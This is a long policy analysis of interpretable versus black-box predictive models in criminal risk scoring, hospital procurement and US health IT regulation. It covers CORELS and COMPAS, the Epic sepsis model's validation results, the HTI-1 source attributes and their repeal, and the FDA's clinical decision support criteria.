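Secrecy and complexity also make it hard to combine a score with other facts. COMPAS doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, and judges are supposed to consider that themselves. Rudin suspects that many don't know the score leaves it out. With an open model, they could see that the factor was missing.

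### Three rules against 130 factors

Rudin's main example is a model that fits in four lines. A program called CORELS produced it from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
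- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

error rate + *λ* × number of rules

where *λ* is the price of an extra rule. If *λ* is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Interpretability enters this formula as a quantity, the length of the list, and not as a type of model. Rudin complains that older methods for building decision trees might use 200 conditions where five would do, which is the problem with listing "decision trees" as interpretable.

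COMPAS needs more than 130 factors. According to Rudin, the two models nevertheless have similar rates of correct predictions, false alarms and missed cases on the Broward County data. The long questionnaire also creates more opportunities for mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, and each mistake is independent of the others, the chance of at least one error is:

- COMPAS, 130 entries: 1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%
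- Rule list, 3 entries: 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%

Many of those errors would not change the result, but a typing mistake could give two people with identical histories different scores, and neither person could find the mistake.

This comparison is stronger evidence against COMPAS than against black boxes in general, because experts designed COMPAS by hand rather than fitting it to data with machine learning. Three rules that match COMPAS may not match the best modern method. However, Rudin cites separate studies in which interpretable and standard machine learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

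### How much accuracy interpretable models give up

Rudin argues that accuracy and interpretability don't necessarily conflict, at least for tabular data with meaningful columns, such as age or income. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Being able to read the models helped the team more, because it exposed data errors they could then fix. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered an interpretable model, which they found performed as well as a black box, and won one of the prizes.

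There is also a theoretical reason to expect such results. Many different models usually fit a limited dataset almost equally well, and Rudin calls this group the Rashomon set. The larger the group, the more likely it is to include a simple model. The argument implies that good interpretable models are likely in many fields, but it doesn't guarantee one for any particular task or show how to find it.

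Independent evidence mostly supports Rudin on tabular data. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Whether that is enough depends on the task, since the same shortfall could be trivial in marketing but serious in intensive care. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models, which give each input its own curve and sum the results, compete with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets. But they do worse when the outcome depends on combinations of many inputs, as it might if a drug is dangerous only for older patients with weak kidneys who take a second drug. The same paper notes that boosted trees, which combine many decision trees,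 generally beat deep neural networks on tabular data, so they are often the strongest competitor to interpretable models there.

*Trust in AI* (2022) argues that a weak transparent model deserves less trust than a strong black box. That is a fair objection to requiring interpretable models everywhere. It doesn't apply to Rudin's rule, which covers only cases where the two models perform equally well.

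### What the mandate would require

Rudin would require sellers to show that no transparent model could do the same job, and suggests treating the sale of an unnecessary black box as false advertising. Developers could receive a lump sum for an interpretable model and release it publicly instead of charging for each use. Rudin also proposes a weaker rule, under which anyone introducing a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. Rudin concedes that an overly broad mandate could drive companies away from useful work.

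The strict version is hard to enforce because it asks sellers to prove a negative. A company can report that its own attempts at an interpretable model fell short, but not that nobody could have built a better one. Even comparing two existing models takes a lot of data. Suppose a seller tests both on the same *n* past cases and they give different answers on a share *d* of them. The 95% margin of error on the difference in accuracy is roughly

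1.96 × √(*d* / *n*)

If the models disagree on 20% of 1,000 cases, the margin of error is 2.8 percentage points, so two models that appear tied could actually differ by that much. Narrowing the margin to one point takes about 7,700 cases. A large bank already has these records, while a single hospital might need years to collect them. The regulator would also have to decide how small a gap counts as equal, and whether missed cases matter more than false alarms.

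Building the interpretable model costs money too. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to construct a medical scoring system by hand before turning to software. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those that explicitly optimise for sparse models take significantly longer to train. Rudin acknowledges that many organisations lack the staff for this work, but argues that avoiding a flawed model is worth the expense of an analyst's time when someone's liberty or health is at stake. That seems right for courts and hospitals, but much less obvious for a small firm sorting its email.

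The reporting version avoids most of these difficulties. The seller would publish two accuracy figures, and a buyer could judge whether the gap justified the loss of interpretability. A seller could put little effort into the simpler model, but competitors and researchers could then embarrass it by building a better one. The ICO found that some banks and insurers already make this comparison, training opaque "challenger" models to benchmark the interpretable ones they use with customers. The German catalog comes close to this proposal by asking developers to justify an uninterpretable model. Requiring them to include the accuracy of the best interpretable alternative would make that justification much easier to check.

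### Images and language

Single pixels mean nothing to a person, so a short list of pixel rules would not make an image classifier interpretable. The ICO accepts that the most effective systems for classifying images and recognising speech are likely to be opaque. Rudin responds by redefining interpretability for each field. Colleagues of Rudin built a neural network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs. It might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of clay-coloured sparrows in the training photographs. The similarity scores determine the answer, so the explanation is part of the computation. The network was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on.

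This is a good counterexample to the claim that neural networks can never be interpretable, though the network can be only partly inspected. A birdwatcher can see that it matched two throats, but not why it scored them as similar, because ordinary neural network layers produce that score. A mandate would also depend heavily on its definitions, since Rudin counts this network as interpretable, but a regulator using either list would class it with every other neural network.

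*Proto-lm* (2023) applies a similar idea to language models, explaining each output by pointing to typical examples. The researchers tested it on two classification tasks, including judging whether a text is positive or negative. Human annotators could reproduce the model's decisions more often with these explanations than with those from three common post-hoc methods. But choosing between two labels is far simpler than writing a legal memo or a computer program. For general-purpose models that do such work, nobody has an interpretable substitute of equal performance, so Rudin's strict rule would let developers use the black box without meeting any further requirement. People relying on those models would still need to know what developers understand about them, and a rule that only compares architectures would not provide that information.

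### Interpretable but secret

Rudin notes that, according to its documentation, COMPAS would be an interpretable model if its owner published it. It is a black box only because it is proprietary. A buyer filling in a purchasing form about model architecture could therefore record COMPAS as interpretable because the company's staff can understand it, even though the defendant, the defence lawyer and the judge have no access to the formula.

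Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, accept that companies may legitimately want this combination. A lender that explains every refusal with the exact rule behind it lets competitors copy its model, one application at a time. If lenders can't prevent this, they may stay with black boxes and unfaithful explanations. Rudin had criticised the business of selling secret models seven years earlier, so the later paper is a compromise with that business.

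Their method adds conditions to the true rule before showing it to the applicant. A lender that refuses anyone with an income below \$5,000 could tell a 19-year-old that it refused the application because "income is below \$5,000 and age is 20 or under". The software picks the extra conditions so that the explanation covers as few people in the training data as possible, within a limit on its length. Zhong and colleagues count the explanation as faithful because it includes every condition in the true rule and everyone who fits the explanation would be refused.

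This gives away little to a competitor trying to copy the model, but it could seriously mislead the applicant. The 19-year-old might reasonably wait two years and apply again, then be refused for the same low income, since age never mattered. Zhong and colleagues would add a notice that there may be other reasons for the refusal, but that wouldn't correct this mistake. The lender could truthfully tick "interpretable" and "faithful explanation provided", and the applicant would still not know what to change.

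## Hospital purchasing questions and the Epic sepsis model

Hospitals buy much of their predictive software, and vendors often keep the formula secret, as the owner of COMPAS does. A buyer therefore learns about a model mainly by asking the vendor. Health bodies in Britain and the United States have published lists of questions for buyers to ask, and most of the lists include at least one question on explainability. The sepsis model that the US company Epic built into its hospital records software is a good test of these questions, because independent researchers later found that it performed much worse than Epic had reported.

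### The published questions

Joshi and Cushnan (2020), in *A Buyer's Guide to AI in Health and Care*, set out ten questions for organisations in England's National Health Service (NHS) to consider before buying an AI product. NHS England's *AI buyer's guide assessment template* (2022) turns them into a form for the buyer's staff to complete. The item on explainability begins "How does the vendor evidence model explainability?", which calls for a description. The next question, whether both a trained user and a patient would understand an explanation of the model's predictions, can be answered yes or no. Unlike Canada's difficulty question, this item specifies an audience, but nobody has to check whether a nurse or a patient understands the explanation. Joshi and Cushnan warn that technical tools for quantifying the explainability of black-box models are experimental, and advise buyers to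 consult an expert.

NHS buyers also use the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, a more general form that the manufacturer completes. NHS England's *How Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) works* describes five areas: clinical safety, data protection, technical security, interoperability, and usability and accessibility. Explainability has no section of its own. NHS England cut the number of questions by 25% in February 2026 to make the process less demanding for suppliers and NHS bodies, according to its *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)* page.

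In the United States, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose working groups include hospitals and technology companies, has drafted a model card for vendors to fill in. *The CHAI Applied Model Card Complete Documentation* (2024) has a field for "Transparency, Intelligibility, and Accountability mechanisms, if applicable". The instructions call for a description, with examples such as saliency maps (also called heat maps) and confidence indicators.

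The documentation includes a sample card from Aidoc, a company whose neural network flags head scans that may show bleeding in the brain. In the field on intelligibility, Aidoc listed its user guide, training, a feedback channel and "Explainability and transparency by design". A buyer can't tell from that phrase what a radiologist would see or understand.

Aidoc's answers about testing are far more useful. On 220 scans from five US sites, the network detected 96% of the bleeds and correctly cleared 95% of the scans without one. Those percentages are consistent with 104 scans with bleeding and 116 without. Bleeding is much rarer among ordinary head scans, so a buyer could work out that a larger share of the alerts would be false in practice. Aidoc also disclosed that it had no data on the patients' race, which a buyer could follow up. The Coalition for Health AI presents the card as an illustration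 still under review, and on its *Applied Model Card* page it still describes the whole format as a draft.

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, worked with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) on guidance for hospitals in 2025. The guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, lists the "black box" problem among the risks of AI, but its questions for vendors don't cover it. It advises hospitals to ask how the vendor tested and validated the tool, how it evaluated biases, and whether it will tune or validate the tool on a sample representative of where the hospital will use it. The guidance also recommends CHAI's model card, so a hospital that follows the guidance may still receive an answer about intelligibility. The Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary certification, which covers how a hospital manages AI and does not certify individual products, according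 to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*.

The longest list of questions is in the *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry coalition that advises the US government on threats to the health sector. The guide has 25 general questions for vendors and 69 more about AI, two of which concern explainability. Both begin with a yes-or-no question, followed by requests for descriptions and sample explanations.

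| Document | Item on explainability | Answer required | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS England, buyer's template | "How does the vendor evidence model explainability?" | Description, then yes or no | Trained users and patients |
| Coalition for Health AI, model card | "Transparency, Intelligibility, and Accountability mechanisms, if applicable" | Description | Not specified |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI, guidance | None | None | None |
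| Health Sector Coordinating Council, question 13 | "Do clinicians or users have visibility into how AI outputs are generated" | Yes or no, then description and examples | Clinicians or users |
| Health Sector Coordinating Council, question 35 | "Can the AI system provide meaningful explanations for its decisions?" | Yes or no, then description and examples | Users, according to their sophistication |

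Most of these items call for at least some description, but none requires a test result, such as the share of nurses who could predict the model's output after reading an explanation. All four documents do include questions about tests of the model's performance.

### An interpretable model that missed most cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection causes organs to fail. Prompt fluids and antibiotics reduce deaths, so hospitals want software that warns them early. Epic's model calculates a risk score from data already in the patient's record and updates the score throughout the stay.

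The first version was a penalised logistic regression. It worked like the pneumonia model described earlier, but the developer chose the weights by minimising

prediction error + *λ* × total size of the weights

The penalty *λ* works as it does in CORELS, except that it discourages large weights instead of extra rules. This makes the model less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. Logistic regression is on both the German and the British lists of interpretable models. Epic's engineers could have read every weight, but hospitals knew much less because the model was proprietary.

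Wong, Otles and colleagues tested this version in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They compared its scores with what happened in 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these, or about 7%. They counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, a threshold within the range Epic recommended.

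| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Three of the measures in the NHS template, or close relatives of them, follow from this table:

- Sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases that the model caught: 843 / 2,552 = 33%
- Positive predictive value, the share of alerts that were right: 843 / 6,971 = 12%
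- Alert burden, the share of hospitalisations with an alert: 6,971 / 38,455 = 18%

The Epic model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. It also added little to what doctors already knew, since only 183 of the sepsis patients it flagged had not received antibiotics in time.

Researchers usually summarise the performance of such a model by its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. At Michigan the AUC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from studies at three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. A lower alert threshold would have caught more cases and raised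 more false alarms, but it would not have changed the AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients.

Michigan is only one health system, but its result was not an outlier. The same meta-analysis combined three studies, one of which covered nine hospital systems, and found an AUC of 0.65 across 922,754 cases. The results differed widely between hospitals. The researchers estimated that 99.7% of the variation was not due to chance, though chance causes little variation in samples this large. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital therefore couldn't have relied on an average from elsewhere to predict how the model would perform on its own patients.

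### Which questions would have helped

If a hospital had put all these questions to Epic before 2021, Epic could have answered "yes" to both of the Health Sector Coordinating Council's explainability questions and described how each input raised or lowered the score. Even a clinician who fully understood that description would have learned from it only why a particular patient scored 7, not how many patients with sepsis scored below 6.

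A hospital that asked Epic for the model's AUC would have received a misleadingly good answer, since Epic reported much higher figures than outside researchers later found. Sensitivity and positive predictive value would also mislead if the vendor calculated them only at favourable sites. Any purchasing form has this weakness if it doesn't require vendors to state the source of their figures.

The NHS template's question about whether validation was internal or external would have been more useful. Joshi and Cushnan count a validation as external only if a third party runs it on independent data that the developer has not had access to. Epic had little evidence of that kind, so it would have had to leave a gap in its answer. The hospital would have learned from the gap that nobody independent had established that the model was good, though this wouldn't have meant the model was poor.

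The Joint Commission's question about validating on a representative sample comes closest to exposing the problem. Although it needs only a yes or no, a vendor that agrees must then produce test results for patients like the hospital's own, whereas a "yes" about explainability commits the vendor to nothing further.

A better understanding of the model could have helped in one way, by showing that its inputs included doctors' orders for antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so an alert triggered by the order may arrive too late to be useful. A nurse or doctor who read a few sample explanations could have spotted this problem, much as a nurse might have questioned the asthma weight in the pneumonia model. The Health Sector Coordinating Council asks vendors for such samples, which may be the most valuable part of its explainability questions. But hospitals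 would still have needed to test the model, because a clinician who noticed the antibiotic orders couldn't have guessed that it would miss 67% of cases.

### Version 2

Epic later replaced the model. Casey Ross of the news site STAT reported in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (2022) that the company had changed how it defined the onset of sepsis and made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders. Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it.

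The new version reportedly uses gradient-boosted trees, as XGBoost does. If so, Epic replaced a type of model on the interpretable lists with one that would count as a black box under the ICO's two columns. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 in 227,091 hospital stays at four US health systems. The hospitals differed from those in the earlier studies, and Epic changed several things at once, so the trees may account for little of the improvement. Still, a buyer who chose the version with the more interpretable type of model would probably have picked the worse one.

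Version 2 did not solve the false alarm problem. The four-system study found a low positive predictive value and a high alert burden, with large differences between institutions. A model can have a good AUC and still have a low positive predictive value when the condition is uncommon. Joshi and Cushnan give an example with 10,000 patients, of whom 100 have the condition. The model catches 97 of them and correctly clears about 98% of the rest, but its 210 false alarms make up more than two-thirds of its alerts.

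The way researchers count predictions can also change the result. Many studies of sepsis models evaluate each patient only once, for instance by the highest score during the stay. If a model scores a patient every hour for five days, any of the 120 scores could trigger an alert, but the evaluation uses only one. A patient-level figure can therefore look acceptable while nurses face repeated alerts about the same person. For this reason, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* criticises studies that lack a comprehensive approach. A hospital that asks for an AUC should also ask whether it is per patient or per prediction.

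### How many hospitals test what they buy

The four-system study recommends that every hospital using version 2 validate it locally, but many hospitals don't do this for their predictive models. In *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (2025), Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues analysed 2023 survey responses from 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from their records software supplier. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had tested their accuracy on local data and 44% had tested them for bias.

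Those figures may well have risen since 2023. They are also self-reported by hospitals, and a hospital could count anything from a quick look at last month's alerts to a study like Michigan's as a test. So 61% probably overestimates how many tested rigorously.

Hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they had higher operating margins, belonged to larger systems or developed their own models. Independent hospitals with little money were less likely to, and they also have the fewest people who could spot a bad model in other ways. Community health centres have similar difficulties. Slides on the Coalition for Health AI's 2026 guidance, hosted by CHCANYS, a New York State association of these centres, list limited IT, small compliance teams, staff turnover and little power to negotiate with vendors.

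### The case for a short form

A small hospital could fairly say it can manage only a short form, because nobody there has the time to put 94 questions to each vendor or the training to judge the answers. The Health Sector Coordinating Council accepts this and tells small and rural organisations to concentrate on a baseline set of questions. NHS England's cuts to its form suggest that larger organisations find long forms burdensome too.

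Even with trained staff, a small hospital may have too few patients for a good test. To estimate a model's sensitivity to within ten percentage points, it needs up to

*n* = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96 cases of sepsis

That means about 1,370 hospitalisations at Michigan's rate of 7%. A hospital with 1,000 admissions a year would need about 16 months of records, and someone would have to determine which of those patients really had sepsis.

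These are strong reasons to keep the form short, but not to ask about explainability instead of testing. A small hospital could ask who outside the company has tested the model, on how many patients, with what results at the recommended threshold, and how many alerts a day to expect. A vendor with good evidence can answer in a few lines, and a nurse manager can understand "eight alerts for every real case" without knowing what an AUC is. If the form has room for one more question, the hospital could request a few sample explanations and show them to the staff who would receive the alerts.

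The hospital could also leave much of the testing to others. Several small hospitals could pool their records, or a larger neighbour could share its results, though results from elsewhere are less reliable because sites vary widely. The vendor could run the model silently on past records and compare its scores with the outcomes. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's sample contract goes further by requiring the vendor to monitor performance and notify the hospital within 48 hours of any drop beyond an agreed limit. A small hospital may struggle to get such terms from a company the size of Epic, so hospitals have good reason to negotiate as a group.

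Purchasing questions also have no effect if nobody asks them. The Health Sector Coordinating Council warns that records systems have activated AI features without anyone at the hospital assessing the risks. Since most hospitals with predictive models get them from their records supplier, many may never make a separate decision to buy one. They would need to question the supplier when it turns the feature on, perhaps years after they signed the contract.

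## The US disclosure rule for hospital software, 2024 to 2026

Since January 2025, a US federal rule called HTI-1 has required developers of certified health records software to show users 31 items of information, known as source attributes, about each predictive tool they supply. The items include who funded the tool and how well it performed in tests. Hospitals get this information without having to bargain for it. The requirement ends on 28 December 2026 because the agency that wrote it concluded that it cost too much and did too little.

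### Why developers had to comply

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, runs a certification program for health software under a 2009 law. Approved laboratories test whether a product can perform certain functions, such as exporting a patient's record, and certification bodies certify the products that pass. ONC's public list had 707 active certifications in June 2025.

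Certification is legally voluntary, but a developer that sells to hospitals can hardly do without it. Medicare pays hospitals less if they fall short of the requirements of its interoperability program, which include using certified software. Certified software supports care at more than 96% of US hospitals, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*. On 1 January 2025, according to ONC's (2023) timeline, the new decision support requirements became part of the "Base EHR" definition, which lists the core functions these hospitals' software must have. A developer that ignored them would have risked losing its hospital customers.

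Since 2012, ONC had required software to show the source of its clinical advice, such as a bibliographic citation. This works for a reminder based on a published guideline, but a model trained on patient records may have no article to cite. ONC (2024) therefore included a longer list of required information for predictive tools in HTI-1. Alabama HIMSS's *Healthcare Reform* describes these tools as algorithms or models that derive relationships from training data and use them to predict, classify, recommend, evaluate or analyse. A sepsis alert qualifies, and so can a reminder or an order form if such a model drives it.

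### The 31 source attributes

The regulation sorts the attributes into nine groups.

| Group | Items | What the developer describes |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Who developed and funded the tool, and what it produces |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients, users and role in the decision |
| Cautions | 2 | Known risks and limits, and cases where users should not rely on the tool |
| Development and inputs | 4 | Which patients the training data covered, and whether inputs include characteristics such as race or age |
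| Fairness in development | 2 | How the developer tried to make the output fair and reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | Who tested the tool on outside data, where and how |
| Performance | 5 | Validity and fairness in the original data and in outside data, and studies of patient outcomes |
| Maintenance | 4 | How the developer monitors the tool, and how it performs on local data |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects problems |

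None of the 31 items is about interpretability. A developer doesn't have to name the type of model, explain how it weighs its inputs or give a reason for any particular output. A nurse could learn from them that the number on the screen is a risk score, but not why a particular patient scored 7. The item on inputs covers only certain personal and social characteristics, so Epic could have completed it for its first sepsis model without mentioning antibiotic orders as an input.

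This omission is easy to defend after the sepsis case, in which hospitals most needed independent test results, which HTI-1 covers in detail. The rule comes close to requiring graded evidence, but the evidence is about how well a tool performs, not how well anyone understands it. According to AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria*, the attributes were also meant to help organisations judge whether a tool is fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. ONC estimated that, with this information, hospitals would choose better sepsis models and save up to \$3 billion over ten years.

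### When a blank field is enough

Records developers must fill in the attributes only for tools they supply as part of a certified product. According to ONC's *Decision Support Interventions* page, this includes tools another company built, if the records developer supplies them. If a hospital adds a tool itself, the records software only has to provide fields that the hospital or the tool's maker can complete. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists health systems, outside developers and publishers of medical education among these third parties.

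Nobody has to complete those fields. Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2* reports that ONC proposed requiring software to indicate when another party's attributes were unavailable, but did not finalise that requirement. A certified product can therefore show 31 blank fields for a third-party tool and still comply. The hospital can't tell whether the maker never tested the tool, refused to share the results or hasn't entered them.

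Developers may mark some items as unavailable for the tools they supply, including items on external validation. This is more informative than a blank because the hospital learns that it has no outside results to rely on. The gap for third-party tools also affects fewer hospitals than it might seem. In the 2023 survey described earlier, 79% of hospitals with predictive models got models from their records supplier.

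### Checking the field and checking the answer

A laboratory can confirm in minutes that a field exists and that the right users can open and edit it. Confirming that the contents are true requires obtaining patient records, comparing the tool's scores with patients' outcomes and recalculating the results. Certification programs test what software can do, so they are much better suited to checking the fields than to verifying their contents.

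Even an accurate answer may not help the hospital reading it. The results Epic reported for its first sepsis model could have been accurate for the three sites they came from, and they would have properly filled the performance field, but the model did much worse at Michigan.

When ONC later proposed cutting the certification program, in ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), it complained that people expected too much of the security criteria. (ASTP stands for Assistant Secretary for Technology Policy, a title the office also used at the time.) Some people assumed that certification involved simulated attacks on the software, but a product only had to show that it supported basic functions such as controlling who can log in. A hospital that sees a completed performance field in a certified product could just as easily assume that someone has verified the number.

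Medicare's WISeR pilot, in which AI helps to review treatment requests in six states, illustrates what checking results can reveal, though it isn't hospital records software and HTI-1 doesn't govern it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. If clinicians kept all of the AI's approvals, they also approved 58% of the requests it had not (22 of every 38), a figure that inspecting completed fields would not have produced.

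### The case for dropping the requirement

On 29 December 2025, ONC proposed to remove the source attributes and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. One reason was President Trump's January 2025 order for agencies to review actions taken under the previous administration's order on AI. ONC acknowledged that it had proposed HTI-1 more than six months before the earlier order, but said many of the rule's assumptions matched that order's goals.

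ONC also argued that hardly anyone used the attributes. Software developers had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use them during care. ONC said it had no public evidence of any doctor, nurse or administrator opening, recording or changing "a single source attribute". It had also found no evidence that the requirement had led a hospital to withdraw a poor algorithm or test one on local data. It concluded that it had been wrong to expect the information to help hospitals choose tools, and that the savings it had predicted, including from better sepsis models, were not appearing.

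Developers also complained that it was unfair for them to have to meet HTI-1's requirements when many other technology companies selling similar tools did not. ONC agreed that the treatment was inconsistent but said its legal powers were too limited to fix it. The developers' objection to the rule's scope is reasonable, but extending the requirements to those other companies through another agency would address it as well as repeal does.

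The evidence for low use was thin. ONC's source for what clinicians do was a letter from the EHR Association, a trade group of records software developers, dated 16 April 2025, when the requirement had been in force for 15 weeks. The group's members bear the cost of compliance, so they have an interest in reporting low use. They may still be right, since few nurses probably read about training data during a shift. But the developers could have counted how often users opened the attributes, and ONC cited no such count.

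Elsewhere in the same document, ONC did cite counts. It quoted developers' test reports from real hospitals to show that hospitals used a different function, which reconciles a patient's records from several sources. Epic's customers alone had reconciled 66 million medications. In June 2025, six months after the source attributes became mandatory, ONC announced that it would relax enforcement of this kind of reporting. ONC therefore had a way to measure how often people used its certified functions, but it was winding that reporting down while citing a lack of evidence about the source attributes.

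### What the repeal saves

Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the final rule, HTI-5, will save \$108.1 million a year. ONC assumes that these savings continue forever and discounts them at 7% a year, which gives a present value of roughly

\$108.1 million / 0.07 ≈ \$1.54 billion

This is close to the published total of \$1.55 billion. Both figures cover everything in HTI-5, including cuts unrelated to AI, so the source attributes account for only part of them.

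ONC had earlier estimated a benefit for sepsis of up to \$3 billion over ten years, or up to \$300 million a year. If hospitals had achieved just over a third of that, the benefit would have exceeded the yearly savings from the whole of HTI-5. The estimate was optimistic, because it assumed hospitals would read the attributes, choose better models as a result and treat patients sooner. But in its proposal, ONC put no value on the information hospitals would lose and expected the changes to have no costs. The financial case for repeal therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that nobody used the attributes.

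### The final rule and the objections

On 26 October 2026, ONC released the final HTI-5 rule, which Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes as significantly scaled back. The proposal would have removed 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes 14 and revises seven, as Vaidya (2026) also reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. ONC kept the core privacy and security requirements it had planned to drop, but removed the source attributes as planned.

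It did so even though a large majority of those who commented on the removal opposed it, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some argued that ONC was focusing on the wrong readers, because the attributes mainly serve the hospital staff who buy tools, govern their use and investigate safety problems. A hospital's AI committee can study the attributes before a tool goes live, then use them later to compare the developer's description with what the tool did.

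ONC accepted that transparency has value but replied that clinicians rarely opened the information during care and that compliance costs discouraged investment. It also said that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. But many decision support tools fall outside the FDA's device rules, so only the discrimination rule would still apply to them.

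The EHR Association (2026) was still studying HTI-5 when it responded, but welcomed several changes as good for developers and health care providers. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the final rule, predicts that lower barriers to certification will increase competition and give providers more choice. More choice would help hospitals, but less so without standard information for comparing products.

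### Did itemised disclosure fail?

The repeal is weak evidence that the rule failed. Clinicians probably did ignore the attributes at the bedside, but that is a poor test of the rule, which only required developers to give a limited set of users access to them. HIMSS likewise describes a "limited end-user pool" that could edit them. Reading the attributes at the bedside might not have helped much anyway. In the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw more of a model's workings were worse at noticing its mistakes. A purchasing committee that read the attributes once, before turning a tool on, could have protected every patient the tool later scored.

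The source attributes may also have been hard to find. Developers had to publish summaries of how they managed risk, but they could keep the attributes inside the software. Hospitals comparing products before a purchase, and outside researchers, might therefore have needed the vendor's help to see them. This could explain some of the missing evidence about the disclosures' effects, but it is a guess, because nobody seems to have published a count of how many hospital staff knew where to look.

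Lack of time is the better-supported explanation for the absence of published studies. ONC proposed the repeal 362 days after the requirement began. Hospitals often take months to choose software, and researchers need longer to collect and publish data on what hospitals do. For example, results from the 2023 national survey of how hospitals test their predictive models appeared in 2025. The absence of studies after one year was to be expected, whether or not the rule was working. When the final rule was issued, the attributes had been available for 22 months, which is still a short time for a study that follows a purchase through to its effect on patients.

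None of this shows that the rule succeeded. ONC had no data on how many fields were blank, whether the completed ones were accurate or whether any hospital had changed a decision because of them. It could have surveyed a sample of hospital AI committees and had a few of the performance figures recalculated. A shorter public list, limited to outside test results and known risks, would have cut developers' costs and made the information easier to find.

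Hospitals can still demand the same 31 items by contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and ask for new answers each time the developer updates the model. A large health system may well succeed, but a small hospital negotiating alone is less likely to.

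## The FDA test of whether a clinician can review a recommendation

ONC left the safety of algorithms partly to the FDA, which oversees decision support software only if it counts as a medical device. Congress excluded some of this software from that category in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. One condition is that a health care professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. This is a yes-or-no test of something close to interpretability, and it is much more specific than the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's question about difficulty.

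### Four criteria and two outcomes

The statute, which the US government publishes on govinfo, exempts a software function that meets four criteria:

1. The developer does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
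3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose is also to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

A function that fails any of these criteria is a device, and its developer may need the FDA's clearance or approval before selling it. There is no intermediate category, though the FDA sometimes chooses not to enforce the device rules. The government can also bring exempt software back under those rules if it finds that using the software is reasonably likely to seriously harm someone's health.

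The fourth criterion nevertheless differs from a checkbox because it specifies an audience, health care professionals, and a purpose, letting them use their own judgment. It also applies to one function at a time, so a hospital's records software can contain both device and non-device functions. It doesn't mention model architecture, so a logistic regression could fail if its developer hid the inputs, and a random forest could in principle pass.

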